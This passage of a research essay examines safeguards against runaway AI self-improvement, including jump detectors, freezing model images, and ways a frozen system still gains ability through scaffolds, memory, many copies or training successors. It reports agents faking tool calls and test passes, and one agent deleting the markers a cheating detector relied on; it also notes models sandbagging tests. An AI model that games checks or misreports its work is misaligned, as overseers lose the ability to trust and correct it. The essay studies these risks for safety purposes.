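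METR did not consider any of the three numbers robust. It concluded that Sol was probably not far beyond other leading models, partly because of benchmark scores OpenAI had shared and partly because of the long-term trend in AI capabilities. Relying on the trend is reasonable when judging a single model, but a jump detector can't assume that progress has followed the trend, because that is what it is meant to test. Epoch's index independently supports METR's conclusion, since Sol scored 161.1, about two points below the trend for its July release date.

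A model may also recognise that it is taking a test, or deliberately do worse on it than it could.

### Emergent abilities and the choice of scale

Researchers disagree about whether a sudden jump in a score reflects a sudden change in the model. In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues described "emergent" abilities, which were absent in smaller language models and appeared in larger ones. On tasks such as multi-digit arithmetic, performance stayed near zero as models grew and then rose sharply. A year later, Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued that the scoring method produced many of these jumps. If a five-digit answer counts only when every digit is right, a model that gets each digit right half the time scores 3 percent. At 80 percent per digit it scores 33 percent, and at 95 percent it scores 77 percent. The score rises sharply while the skill improves steadily, and giving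 partial credit removes much of the jump.

Later work has not fully settled the matter. Du and colleagues (2024) compared models by how well they predicted text in training. They found that performance on some tasks stayed at chance until that prediction passed a certain level, even with smoother scores. Schaeffer and other colleagues found that the predictability of a benchmark result depends on the metric used.

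A forum post, *General capability*, argues more broadly that no score has a natural scale. A small gain on a benchmark may reflect a large gain in ability, or the reverse, and the intervals on Epoch's index depend on modelling assumptions, much as those of IQ do. This is a problem for any trigger defined as a multiple of the normal pace, because progress that is twice as fast as usual on one scale can be normal on another. The scale matters less if a laboratory only checks whether a model falls outside the range the laboratory predicted, but it still affects which range looks reasonable.

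A jump that results from all-or-nothing scoring may still matter for a circuit breaker. A research project that needs fifty steps in a row succeeds about 8 percent of the time if each step is 95 percent reliable, and about 60 percent of the time if each is 99 percent reliable. Even if the reliability of each step improves smoothly, a laboratory that could suddenly automate most of its projects would be in a different position. The laboratory would do well to set the trigger on the smooth score, which gives earlier warning, and use the success rate for whole projects to judge how much a jump matters.

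### When ability grows faster than the readings

Every calculation so far assumes that readings come quickly compared with the growth in ability. If D is the time between readings and T is the time in which ability doubles, then by the nth reading it has grown by a factor of

2^(nD/T)

With monthly readings and a doubling time of six months, ability grows by about 60 percent over four readings, and people have time to respond. With a doubling time of one month, it grows 16-fold over the same four readings. If ability doubles every week, it grows nearly 20-fold before the first monthly reading, and if it doubles every day, it grows about a billionfold. In the last two cases, the first score would probably be far enough above the trend to trigger the alarm immediately. The alarm would be correct but too late to help, and no choice of k or h can fix that.

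More frequent readings help only until the test itself becomes the bottleneck. Turchin adds that nobody can measure the intelligence of a quickly changing system. If a system doubled its ability every hour and a test took a day, the system would be almost 17 million times as capable by the end of the test as it was at the start. The improvements counter avoids this delay because it needs no test. A project that edits its own code could reasonably use both, with the counter as a fast, crude limit and the tests as a slower check on how the changes affect performance.

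Another remedy is to bar anyone from training or running the next version until the tests on the last one are complete. This prevents ability from rising further before it has been measured, but it limits development to the speed of the tests. The rule fits fairly naturally in a laboratory that trains one model after another. Public measures such as Epoch's are less suitable because they are usually updated only when a company releases a model, and the company may already have a better one internally.

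### Halts that people can see coming

Stock exchanges announce in advance what size of price fall will halt trading. On 4 January 2016, China introduced a rule that stopped share trading for fifteen minutes when the CSI 300, an index of large companies, fell 5 percent, and for the rest of the day when it fell 7 percent. The index hit both limits that day. On 7 January, it hit both again within half an hour of opening, and the regulator suspended the rule that evening.

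Traders who expect a halt have a reason to sell before it locks them in, and their selling pushes prices towards the limit. Economists call this the magnet effect. The market was already weak, so the rule may not have caused the falls, but on both days prices went from the first limit to the second within minutes of trading resuming. The gap between the limits was also much narrower than on American exchanges, which pause trading after a 7 percent fall and close for the day only after a 20 percent fall.

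A laboratory that expects a halt soon has a similar incentive to start its largest training run early or to postpone the test that would trigger the halt.

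## Freezing the learned model and leaving only working memory

Freezing a model, unlike halting one, needs no measurements. It works in four steps. The developer trains the model and then ends the training. The developer stores the finished weights as a read-only image. Each task starts from that image with an empty working memory. When the task ends, the system erases the working memory. In symbols, the system computes

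output = f(weights, state, input)

where f is the calculation that the model's code carries out and the state is the working memory. A language model writes its output in small pieces called tokens, each a word or part of a word. The program adds every token to the state before it calculates the next one, so the state grows during a task while the weights stay fixed. (Two runs of the same task can still differ, because most products pick among the likely tokens at random. The random numbers count as part of the input.)

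If Lenat had run Eurisko this way, it would have started every night from the same rules. Restarting would have removed H59, but also everything the program had learned about fleets. A save-and-shutdown, by contrast, keeps the system as it is when it stops.

### Origins

The idea has no clear originator. *Catching Treacherous Turn* (Turchin, 2021) includes both halves of it in a list of more than fifty ways to confine an AI. (The "treacherous turn" is Bostrom's name for the moment when an AI starts to work against its owners.) One way is to build a trained neural network into read-only memory so that nobody can modify it. Another is to reset the AI's memory between tasks. The fixed network is meant to prevent self-improvement, and the reset is meant to prevent the AI from planning over long periods.

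Turchin also suggests the Harvard architecture, a computer design that keeps programs and data in physically separate memories. Most computers hold both in one memory, so a program could in principle read and change its own code as data. He thinks a dedicated AI might still move data across the divide, but only slowly and visibly. He does not expect any item on his list to contain a superintelligent system, though he thinks a combination might contain one of roughly human ability.

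A contributor to a forum discussion of Friendly AI proposed a simpler approach. People would make it impossible for the AI to rewrite its own code, prove that the fixed program is safe, and only then switch it on. When they wanted a more capable AI, they would ask this one to design it, then prove the new program safe before switching it on. This way, nobody has to prove that a program will keep its goals while it rewrites itself, which is probably a much harder problem.

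Another contributor objected that, by Rice's theorem, no general method can determine what an arbitrary program will do. The proposer answered that the AI would have to supply a proof, which people would only have to check, and that they would not switch on the new program without one. This is a good answer to the theorem, but nobody knows how to write such a proof for a large neural network, so present systems have to be tested instead.

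A second objection, which is harder to meet, is that a program with fixed code can still improve by changing its data, which may include heuristics or even another program that the fixed code carries out. Eurisko's rules were data in this sense, so a read-only copy of the code that ran them would have left every rule open to change. A frozen image therefore has to include anything the system treats as lasting instructions, whatever form it takes.

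Freezing also has an engineering justification that does not depend on proofs. Drexler (2019) argues in *Reframing Superintelligence* that developing AI systems and using them are separate activities, and that a system built for use need not contain the tools for development. An online translation service, for example, does not need to train translation systems. Developers can change a model profoundly and then keep it fixed while it is in use.

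Drexler sees several advantages in this. Development can use far more computation, time and data than any single task requires, including experience gathered by many copies at once. A central system for self-driving cars could learn from millions of miles of driving a day, more than any one car could ever drive. Perhaps most important, in his view, developers can test a stable product extensively before anyone uses it.

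He expects AI to automate more and more of the development work, and he thinks progress in the basic technology could safely be open-ended and fast. His argument therefore supports freezing the system that people use, but it lets the laboratory's own cycle of improvement continue.

### What freezing gives

Test results for a frozen system apply to the system that people will run, which matters a good deal for rare, serious errors. Turchin gives the example of an AI with a 1 in 10,000 chance of a tragic error each time somebody uses it. The chance of no such error over 1,000 uses is about 90 percent. By the same arithmetic, it falls to 37 percent over 10,000 uses and to about 1 in 22,000 over 100,000. He concludes that people should use the most powerful systems as rarely as possible.

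The calculation assumes that the risk is the same every time. A system that starts each task from the same weights and an empty memory comes much closer to this than one that changes as it works. To show with 95 percent confidence that the error rate is no higher than 1 in 10,000, a developer would need about 30,000 test tasks without such an error. The developer could do this once for a frozen system, but if the system learns in use, the results might no longer apply after any update.

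The tests also have to resemble the tasks that people will set, which is hard to ensure for a general assistant because its users keep finding new uses for it. Identical copies share their faults, so an input that makes one copy fail will probably make all of them fail until the developer replaces the image.

A second benefit is that errors do not accumulate. If a frozen system picks up a false belief from a web page on Monday, it has lost the belief by Tuesday. *In-Cell Learning* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured what can happen when the weights are not frozen, by updating language models to teach them one set of facts after another. After five later updates, one model retained only 19.3 percent of what it had learned from the first set. Mixing old material into each new lesson raised this to 84.8 percent.

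The changes also affected abilities unrelated to the lessons. Over one cycle of six updates, the model's score on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense reasoning, fell by 13.7 points, including 8.2 points from the first update. A developer who had tested the model only before release would have had an inaccurate score from the first update on.

The third benefit is rollback. If a new version behaves badly, the developer can restore an earlier image and have exactly the system that ran before. Rollback does not undo what the newer version did outside the system, such as sending an email or publishing code, and it does not remove a fault that was already in the earlier image.

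### What the image must include

A developer who froze only the weights would leave much of the system free to change. Many developers specialise a model by loading a small file of extra weights on top of the main ones, and the image should include that file. It should also include the code that runs the model and settings such as the numerical precision and how the model picks tokens.

The scaffold should be frozen too, including its standing instructions, list of tools and rules for when to stop. A one-line change that lets the model run commands on a computer may affect what the system can do more than weeks of further training would.

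Persistent memory is the part a developer could most easily overlook. If the system reads notes from earlier tasks when it starts a new one, its starting state is not empty. The developer can leave such memory out or include a read-only copy that is the same for every task.

An image cannot capture everything the system uses, because search results, websites and other companies' models change every day. The developer can keep a record of which outside services the system used, or give it a stored collection of documents in place of the live web. Using a stored collection makes the system easier to test but less useful.

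A model's file can also stay intact while a different model runs. Liu and colleagues did this on purpose, using quantization, which saves space by rounding each weight to one of a few permitted values. Suppose the permitted values are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. Any weight between 0.15 and 0.25 rounds to 0.2. An update can therefore move a weight from 0.2 to 0.23, which affects the model's answers, and the weight will still round to the 0.2 in the original file.

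Using this leeway, they wrote 83 to 99 percent of a set of real facts into published models from the Qwen3 and Gemma families. The update is a separate file, and removing it restores the original model exactly.

Their reason for doing this is also an argument for freezing. Once a company releases a model, other people produce benchmark reports, security reviews and formal approvals that all refer to one exact set of weights. The authors consider losing that certification, rather than the computing required, to be the main drawback of teaching a deployed model something new. Their method keeps the original available for reference, but they say the updated model is a different function and do not claim that the earlier validation carries over to it.

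An inspector who compared only the stored file with the approved one would find no difference. To know which system is running, the inspector would have to check the weights in the memory of the machine that produces the answers.

### Learning within a task

A frozen model can still learn while it works, which researchers call in-context learning. If a user gives it the manual for a programming library created after its training ended, it can often use the library correctly. The weights do not change, but the manual is now part of the state and affects every later token.

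The model can also learn from its own work. When a reasoning model's approach fails, the attempt stays in working memory and can guide the next one, much as AM built on its own discoveries without changing its heuristics.

There is a limit to how much the text in working memory can carry. With n tokens from a vocabulary of V items, it holds at most

n × log₂ V bits

A million tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 items can hold about 16.6 million bits, or roughly 2 megabytes. A model with a trillion one-byte weights takes up a terabyte, about 480,000 times as much. This comparison is new and uses round numbers, and both figures are upper limits. Ordinary text is repetitive and carries much less information than the maximum, and the weights probably do too.

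While it runs, a model also stores intermediate results for every token, and for a large model these might fill hundreds of gigabytes. This doesn't raise the limit, because the program calculates them from the weights and the text and could do so again. They contain no information that wasn't already in one or the other. (Pictures and sound would need a separate calculation.)

Even 2 megabytes of learning may be harmful. The weights already hold most of what a task requires, and the text may only have to pick out the right part of it, much as a library's shelf mark of a few characters leads to a whole book. A description of one security flaw, or of one better training method, might take only a page.

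The text can also work as a program, because a model that reliably follows written instructions will carry out a procedure it wrote for itself an hour earlier, and 2 megabytes can hold many such procedures. AM's starting concepts and heuristics would probably fit many times over.

For plain facts, working memory may be the better store while it lasts. When Liu and colleagues trained a model on 3,000 facts at once, it could recall 61.2 percent of them. At twenty tokens each, the same facts would take 60,000 tokens, or 6 percent of the working memory in the example, and the model could look each one up. It is less clear whether text can replace skills that take long practice.

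The limit applies to what working memory holds at one moment. At 50 tokens a second, a model would fill a million-token window in about five and a half hours. Many scaffolds then replace the older text with a summary, which means that much more than 2 megabytes can pass through working memory during a long task.

The value of erasing the state therefore depends on what counts as a task. A system that erases its memory only at the end of a six-month project has six months to learn and plan. A developer who wants the reset to be effective also has to limit the length of a task. One suggestion from a forum discussion is to reset the whole system every day as a precaution. A daily reset would make long projects difficult unless some record of the work survived, and that record would be persistent memory.

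### Deployed models in late 2026

Most language models now in use have fixed weights between releases. According to *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026), this is because of catastrophic forgetting, in which a network that learns a new task gets worse at old ones. Developers may therefore start changing weights during use if somebody solves this problem.

Fixed weights are also only part of a frozen image. Someone who downloads an open model such as Qwen3 can keep the file and run it unchanged for years. A customer who uses a model over the internet usually has to trust the company that the weights haven't changed, and the company may change the standing instructions, tools or filters around them at any time.

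Three developments depart from the scheme in different ways.

| System | Weights during a task | What survives the task |
|---|---|---|
| Language model with working memory only | Fixed | Nothing |
| Model with persistent memory | Fixed | Notes or files for later tasks |
| Model with temporary test-time training | Change | Nothing, if the system discards the update |
| Model with continual learning | May change | The changed weights |

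Persistent memory is the most familiar of these. Some assistants save facts about a user and add them to later conversations, and programming tools often leave notes for themselves in a project's files. *Learning on the Job* (2026) deals with agents (models that act through tools over many steps) that learn from feedback during use while their weights stay frozen. In one group of 24 tasks, with four attempts at each, Mistral Large succeeded in 2 of 96 attempts without an external store and in 22 with one. Claude Sonnet 5 went from 13 successes to 19.

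Mistral Large succeeded on about 2 percent of these tasks without the store but could reach 23 percent with it, so a laboratory that tested it only without the store would have underestimated what the same weights could do. A store can also grow without limit. The model can read only part of it at a time, but it can choose a different part for each task.

In test-time training, the system trains briefly on the current task, for example on the worked examples that come with a puzzle, and answers with the adjusted weights. If it then discards the adjustment, the next task starts from the original image, so nothing accumulates. Apart from any random numbers, the update contains no more information than the text the system trained on, and the 2-megabyte ceiling still holds. But the developer tested the original weights, not the adjusted ones that produce the answer, so limiting information is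 not enough to keep the tests valid.

Continual learning departs furthest from the scheme, because the system keeps what it learns, typically in its weights. *Comprehensive AI governance* warns that a model that was safe at release could become unsafe if malicious users feed it harmful data or if it accidentally unlearns its safety training. The paper suggests that monitoring after release might reduce the risk, though much would depend on how the learning worked. Such monitoring would bring back the problems of measurement and delay that freezing was supposed to avoid.

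Liu and colleagues propose a compromise in which every change belongs to a numbered version. A minor version adds an update that the operator can remove exactly. After a few minor versions, the weights have little room left within their rounding intervals, so the operator issues a major version with a new file. This gives good control over the record of changes but does less for the model's ability to learn. In one sequence of six tasks, the score for newly taught material fell from 0.761 on the first task to 0.376 on the last.

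### What freezing costs

The most obvious drawback of freezing a model is that it goes out of date. *Position* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning (training a system through rewards for its actions), disputes the argument that fixed systems are safer because developers can test them thoroughly in advance. It argues that as the world changes, a fixed system either becomes unsafe because its behaviour no longer suits its surroundings, or needs people to intervene, which has its own risks. A system that keeps learning could also adapt to new safety rules, whereas a fixed one might need retraining from scratch.

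This is a strong objection for something like a warehouse robot, whose surroundings may change every week and whose skills are mostly in its weights. It is weaker for a language model, which can read the new rules at the start of each task. And when the worry is runaway self-improvement, regular human intervention is the purpose of the safeguard rather than a defect in it.

A more serious drawback arises in open-ended research. A scientist who spends a year on a problem remembers which approaches failed and also gets better at judging which are worth trying. A frozen system begins every task with the judgement it had when its training ended. Notes can record that an experiment failed, but they are a poor substitute for the practised sense that would have predicted the failure. On this view, a system that cannot learn permanently will be good at problems that fit within one task and much worse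 at those that require it to develop a new kind of expertise along the way. Turchin concedes that completely preventing self-improvement would make machine learning impossible, so he would allow learning and other low-level changes.

The natural reply draws on Drexler's separation of development and use. Each research system keeps a record of its work. The laboratory later trains a new model on the records from many such systems, tests it and stores it as the next image. The learning is permanent, but it happens in steps, and people can examine each step before any system runs on the new model. Drexler would add that a model can learn more from pooled experience than a single system could learn alone.

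Periodically releasing an updated frozen model answers the claim that frozen systems cannot support long research, but only by allowing the models to improve from one release to the next. A project that would benefit from a lesson today has to wait for the next release, and a laboratory in a hurry will want releases more often. A release every three months leaves time for careful tests, but nightly releases amount to continual learning unless the tests can keep up.

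Running many copies of the system in parallel might shorten testing when the tasks are short. A laboratory with enough computers could run 30,000 ten-minute tests at once and finish in about ten minutes. But if the system's real work consists of week-long tasks, and the worst errors tend to come near the end, a realistic test also takes a week, however many copies run at once.

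## How a system gains ability while its model stays frozen

A model's results can improve a lot while its weights stay frozen, because results also depend on how much computation the model gets for each task, what software surrounds it, which notes it can read and how many copies work together. A frozen model can also help train a better one.

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, made an early attempt to put such gains into a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain:

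gain = C′ / C

Here C is the computation used to train the model, and C′ is the amount needed to reach the improved score by training alone. Most of the techniques in the survey raised the score on at least one benchmark by more than a fivefold increase in training computation would have, and some by more than a twentyfold increase would have. The data came from other papers. Also, a gain on one kind of task does not make a model better in general, whereas more training usually does.

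Several of these techniques retrain the model slightly, which a freeze would forbid, but others leave the weights unchanged. Putting a few solved examples in the prompt improved results on one set of language tests as much as a more than 26-fold increase in training computation would have, though the gain was smaller on other tests. Asking the model to reason step by step was equivalent to a more than 9-fold increase on many benchmarks. These figures describe the models of that period. Reasoning models now work step by step without being asked, so developers probably can't get that gain again.

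### More computation per task

A system can spend extra computation on depth, by working longer on one answer, or on breadth, by making many attempts and picking the best. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of n independent attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each attempt has a 5 percent chance of being correct, 100 independent attempts will include at least one correct answer 99.4 percent of the time. The system still has to recognise a correct answer, which is easy for a program that comes with good tests and hard for a business plan.

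A model tends to repeat its mistakes, so its attempts at a task are not really independent. Jaiswal's master's thesis at Carnegie Mellon University, *Towards Smarter and Safer Self-Improving AI* (2026), measured the effect with an unchanged image generator and prompts that combined many requirements. Each step was one new image or one edit. With four steps, separate attempts met every requirement 41 percent of the time, while repeated correction of a single image did so 48 percent of the time. With sixteen steps, the figures were 52 and 69 percent. Correction needs a critic that can identify errors, and on one subset of prompts a better critic raised the score from 69.7 to 74.0 percent.

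Language models show a similar effect. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games that come without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the model's scores at several settings of reasoning effort, all with the same scaffold. Astra scored 17.5 percent at the low setting and 62.7 percent at the maximum. More reasoning did not always help, since Astra scored 35.2 percent with reasoning turned off. The maximum-effort run cost about $26,000 and the low-effort run about $38,000, so a spending limit would have stopped the low-effort run first, despite its lower score.

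A developer could close this route by limiting the computation used per task. The limit would have to cover the whole task, because a scaffold can split it into many short calls. It would also have to tighten over time as more efficient methods get similar results from less computation. Jaiswal trained a small program to choose the mix of depth and breadth for each prompt, and it nearly matched the best fixed mix (72.0 percent against 72.4) with 30 percent less computation. The limit would mostly make the system less useful on hard problems, which are the main reason to run a very capable model.

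### A better scaffold: the Darwin Gödel Machine

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a program that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove that the change will help. Nobody can produce such proofs for a realistic AI system. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the proof with a test. The system began with one programming agent, which consisted of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a short Python program that gave it a command line and a file editor. The agent could rewrite the Python program, but the model's weights stayed frozen throughout.

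In each round, the system picked a parent from an archive of earlier agents. A second frozen model, OpenAI's o1, read the record of a task the parent had failed and proposed one general improvement. The parent then wrote this improvement into a copy of its own code. The new agent took a set of programming tests and joined the archive if it could still edit code, which about half of the new agents could.

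The system chose parents at random, with weights given by

w = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(a − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n)

where a is the agent's test score and n is the number of working children it already has. An agent that solves half the tasks and has nine working children is about as likely to become a parent as a childless agent that solves a fifth of them. This keeps weak agents in play, in case one of them leads somewhere later. The ancestors of the best agent included two that scored lower than their own parents.

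The main test was SWE-bench Verified, in which an agent fixes reported problems in real Python software. After 80 rounds, the score rose from 20 to 50 percent. Zhang and colleagues also ran versions with one part of the method removed or changed, and repeated the comparison on Polyglot, a benchmark in several programming languages.

| Version | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot (50 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
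| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Best agent is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Starting agent makes all the changes | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Only the latest working agent survives | 23.0% | 14.0% |

When the starting agent made all the changes, the score still rose by 19 points, although the improved agents had no part in making them. Self-improvement in the strict sense therefore accounts for at most 11 of the 30 points gained in the full run. That share is uncertain because the full run cost about $22,000 and this control about $10,000. A rule that barred agents from editing themselves but let a fixed program edit them would have left most of the gain in place.

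The changes were ordinary engineering. They let the agent view part of a file instead of all of it, replace a single passage, reject an empty answer and try again, and make several attempts and have a model choose among them. Making several attempts also uses more computation per task, so the scaffold alone does not account for the gain. Human engineers had already brought the same model to 51 percent on the same 200 tasks with a scaffold called OpenHands.

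The 50 percent figure is probably somewhat high, because the system selected its best agent on the same tasks that produced the score. On Polyglot, the score fell from 38.0 percent to 30.7 when the researchers later ran the full benchmark. SWE-bench also has flaws. OpenAI audited 138 of its problems in February 2026 and found that at least 59 percent of those had tests that reject correct solutions. It also found that leading models had been trained on some of the benchmark's problems. Epoch AI rated the benchmark "Flawed" that September. The agent evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9 percent on Polyglot, which was not used to evolve it, compared with 14.2 percent for the starting agent. This is better evidence that the gain was real.

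The improved scaffold also worked with other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet in place of the older model, the starting agent solved 19.0 percent of the SWE-bench tasks and the evolved one solved 59.5 percent. On Polyglot, the evolved agent beat the starting one by only about one point after similar swaps. A laboratory that releases a new frozen model can therefore get a jump in performance from a scaffold it developed with the previous one.

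An improvements counter would not have halted this system. It multiplied its score by two and a half in two weeks while trying 80 changes, far below Yudkowsky's limit of 50,000.

#### What the researchers saw on safety

Zhang and colleagues ran every agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment, with a time limit. They kept the full family tree of code changes and found no sign of malicious behaviour. In a separate experiment, however, they found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes cheated by writing fake tool calls and results, including reports of passing tests it had never run. The researchers asked the system to fix this. To detect fake calls, they used special markers that the agent's code recorded at every real tool call. If a marker appeared in the model's own text, the call was fake.

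One agent got a perfect score after two modifications in its line of descent. It had removed the code that recorded the markers, against its instructions, so the detector had nothing to find. The researchers had hidden the detector from the agents, and they report that such cheating was more common when they left it visible. The case resembles that of Eurisko's H59 forty years earlier, but it occurred in a system whose model could not change. Zhang and colleagues suggest exploring a part of the system that the agent cannot modify and that can evaluate and halt the rest, which is close to Lenat's protected layer with an automatic halt added.

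The agents in this experiment could not change the procedure for choosing parents and keeping the archive. But according to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), a later system called Hyperagents can also edit the procedure it uses to modify itself.

### The same model on two scaffolds

In September 2026, ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra on two harnesses and published both results on the same day. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model keeps. The Provider Adapter harness, which uses features OpenAI designed, also preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and condenses a long history when space runs out. Astra's best score was 62.7 percent on the Standard harness and 99.9 percent on the Provider Adapter harness, and the better run was cheaper. Even with reasoning turned off, Astra scored 96.7 percent on the Provider Adapter harness.

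OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains how this happened with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. ARC Prize's scaffold discarded the model's reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The scaffold also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. Fixing both problems raised the score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and the model wrote a sixth as much text.

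Not every model will improve this much with a cleverer scaffold. Astra already had the ability, but the Standard harness made it hard to use. Performance differences between competent scaffolds are often small. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) found that neither of these commercial programming tools seemed to beat METR's simpler scaffolds with Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, the choice of scaffold changed the number of tokens per solved task by a factor of up to 40, but the success rate by no more than 8 percentage points. *What Does a Harness Repair* (2026) cites several studies in which the gains from a scaffold vanished once the comparison system was given the same amount of computation.

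There is also a theoretical reason to expect some real gains. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) shows that a model may be able to carry out every step of a procedure but still be unable to represent the whole procedure. A scaffold that stores intermediate results and prompts the model for one step at a time can then reach an answer the model could not produce alone.

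A change of scaffold can also distort a jump detector's results. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9 percent with Sol's 7.8 percent, which came from the Standard harness. With the same harness for both models, the rise was 55 points instead of 92. Davidson and colleagues recommend a "safety buffer", which means starting protective measures below the level of ability that seems dangerous, to leave room for improvements found after testing.

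A read-only scaffold only partly blocks this route, because a system that can run code can build a new scaffold while it works. In another set-up, where it could run programs, Astra wrote its own tools for each game. For one maze with guards, it built a route planner, a combat solver and a program that predicted the patrols. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-agent, which revises its own tools during a task. A developer could forbid the system to run code, but the system would then lose most of its value to programmers. A compromise that keeps more of that value is to let the system build tools, then erase them along with the working memory.

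### Persistent memory

Mistral Large, as described earlier, gained a great deal from a store of lessons. Jaiswal tested memory on longer work. A programming agent built on GPT-5.4 tried to improve the training of small models in six machine-learning tasks, with 40 experiments on each. In one condition, the agent kept notes on each task, on each family of related tasks and on research in general, while in the other it had none of these notes.

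The notes improved the result in five of the six tasks, though one of them only barely, and made the sixth slightly worse. The average improvement over all six was 1 percent. The largest gain was in recognising diseases of cassava leaves, where accuracy rose from 83.1 to 84.9 percent, or about a tenth fewer errors. Jaiswal calls the results preliminary. The version with notes also made extra model calls to write them, so the comparison doesn't completely isolate the effect of memory.

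The notebooks show what the agent carried from one task to the next. On the cassava task, it discovered that the computer was loading pictures too slowly to keep up with training. On a later task, telling cats from dogs, it checked the loading first, fitted about 145 passes through the data into ten minutes instead of 86, and cut its error measure by 9 percent. It also mistakenly recommended in its notes a method of averaging weights for images generally, because the method had worked well on the cats and dogs. The agent narrowed that rule after the method failed on two other tasks.

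The gains here are much smaller than Mistral Large's. The agent without notebooks could already make 40 attempts at every task, so memory had less to add. The effect could be larger over months of connected research, but six short tasks can't show whether it is.

To close this route, a developer has to erase more than the notebooks, because anything that one task can write and a later task can read will serve as memory, including a comment in a program, a saved email or a file name. For a programming assistant, the finished code is a record of what worked. Erasing the code would make the assistant pointless, so a realistic freeze would keep it, delete the private notes and have people review any lessons worth keeping. The system would then repeat some of its mistakes on every project.

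### Many copies

The computers used to train a large model can then run a great many copies of it. In a talk at Anthropic in September 2023, Davidson gave an illustrative figure of 40 million runs of the network per second, each producing one token, for an AI able to do all the work of AI researchers. If matching one second of a person's work took a thousand tokens, those computers would do the work of 40,000 people working around the clock. At the time, hundreds of people worked on the best systems at AI laboratories.

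Copies of a model can avoid repeating each other's work if a scaffold divides the task among them. In the 2023 survey, an agent called LATS, which searches through many possible solutions and learns from failed ones, improved performance on a programming test as much as using more than 10 times the training computation would have. It cost about 80 times as much to run. Adding copies does not remove every bottleneck. Many questions in machine learning need experiments that take weeks, which Davidson considered the strongest objection to very fast progress.

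Copies could also increase their own number. In an example of Davidson's, one AI takes three months to write three research papers, and the findings let the same computers run two copies. Suppose the next doubling needs four papers. Two copies will write them in two months, so progress speeds up although each doubling is harder than the last. If it needs eight papers, they will take four months, and progress slows down. In general, if each doubling takes r times the effort of the one before, the time for the kth doubling is

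T(k) = 3 × (r/2)^(k−1) months

Progress speeds up when r is below 2. With r at 4/3, as in the faster case, all the doublings together would take nine months, so in practice some physical limit would stop the process first. Davidson cites evidence from image-recognition software that put r slightly below 2, but he stresses that the data were very noisy and might not apply to such an AI.

A frozen image that includes the running code and its numerical precision would prevent much of this gain in efficiency, but it would not stop a laboratory from buying or renting more computers. A safeguard should therefore meter the total computation used by one project and the messages between copies. Limiting all copies would be very expensive, since a company with millions of customers needs many of them. Copies that serve separate customers and cannot communicate are much less of a concern than the same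 number working together on AI research.

### Building a successor

A frozen model can also do much of the work a laboratory does to improve its models, such as writing the program that trains the next one. Zhang and colleagues say their method could in principle rewrite a training program too, but they left that for future work because training large models takes a lot of computation.

Jaiswal's experiments are a small version of a model training its successors, since the GPT-5.4 agent edited code that trained other models. Those models trained for at most ten minutes, and none could have replaced the agent. The agent also worked on simulated robots. In a drawer-opening task, it noticed that the reward stopped rising before the drawer was open far enough. It rewrote the reward, and the robot's score rose from 40.9 to 66.5. In another task, picking up a nut, success in training peaked above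 90 percent, but videos showed that the final robot could not keep hold of the nut. A laboratory that lets a model judge its own successors would need checks at least as strict as reviewing those videos.

Training runs impose a delay, but Davidson argues that it may shrink when it matters most. If better methods made training 10,000 times as efficient, a laboratory could stop after one month instead of three and still keep a more than 3,000-fold gain.

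Closing this route means controlling who can start a training run, how large it may be and whether a model's work went into it. A complete ban would also cover the leaf-disease classifier and much ordinary science. A size limit would exempt those and target runs that could produce a rival to the frozen model. Even then, the laboratory could not use the model, its best researcher, on the work it probably values most, and staff could get around the ban by typing in the model's suggestions themselves.

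### The unit to freeze

Freezing the model closes none of these routes, but it is still worth doing because the weights are the hardest part for people to inspect after a change. Freezing the whole system, including its scaffold, and giving it no persistent memory goes much further. This prevents two of the routes from producing anything that lasts beyond a task, and makes it possible to enforce a limit on computation and copies. The whole system is also the right unit to test, since Astra's two scores belong to two different systems.

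To prevent runaway self-improvement, a freeze has to cover the laboratory as well as the model, because a frozen model can still do the research for its replacement. A laboratory could keep its deployed systems frozen and require separate approval for each large training run. This would slow AI research, as intended, while preserving most everyday uses of the systems.

A laboratory can freeze only the copies of a model that it controls. Once people outside have the weights, they can add a scaffold, a memory or further training without asking the laboratory. Davidson and colleagues put the computation for training GPT-4 at around $50 million and note that fine-tuning sometimes costs less than 0.01 percent of the original training, which would be under $5,000.

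## Thresholds at AI companies for AI-accelerated research

The pace of progress is the obvious thing to measure in a laboratory that uses its models to build better ones. AI companies have written limits on this pace into their safety policies. If AI makes progress a certain number of times faster than before, the company has to take precautions or stop. Such a rule has the same four parts as a circuit breaker, but people handle most of them. Staff estimate the pace, executives decide whether it has crossed the limit, and the same executives usually decide what stops and when work resumes.

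### Five times the pace of 2024

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on dangerous abilities, tracks AI self-improvement, biological and chemical weapons, and hacking, and sets two levels for each. A model reaches the High level for self-improvement when, compared with what OpenAI's researchers had in 2024, it helps them as much as giving each one a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. The company must then tighten security.

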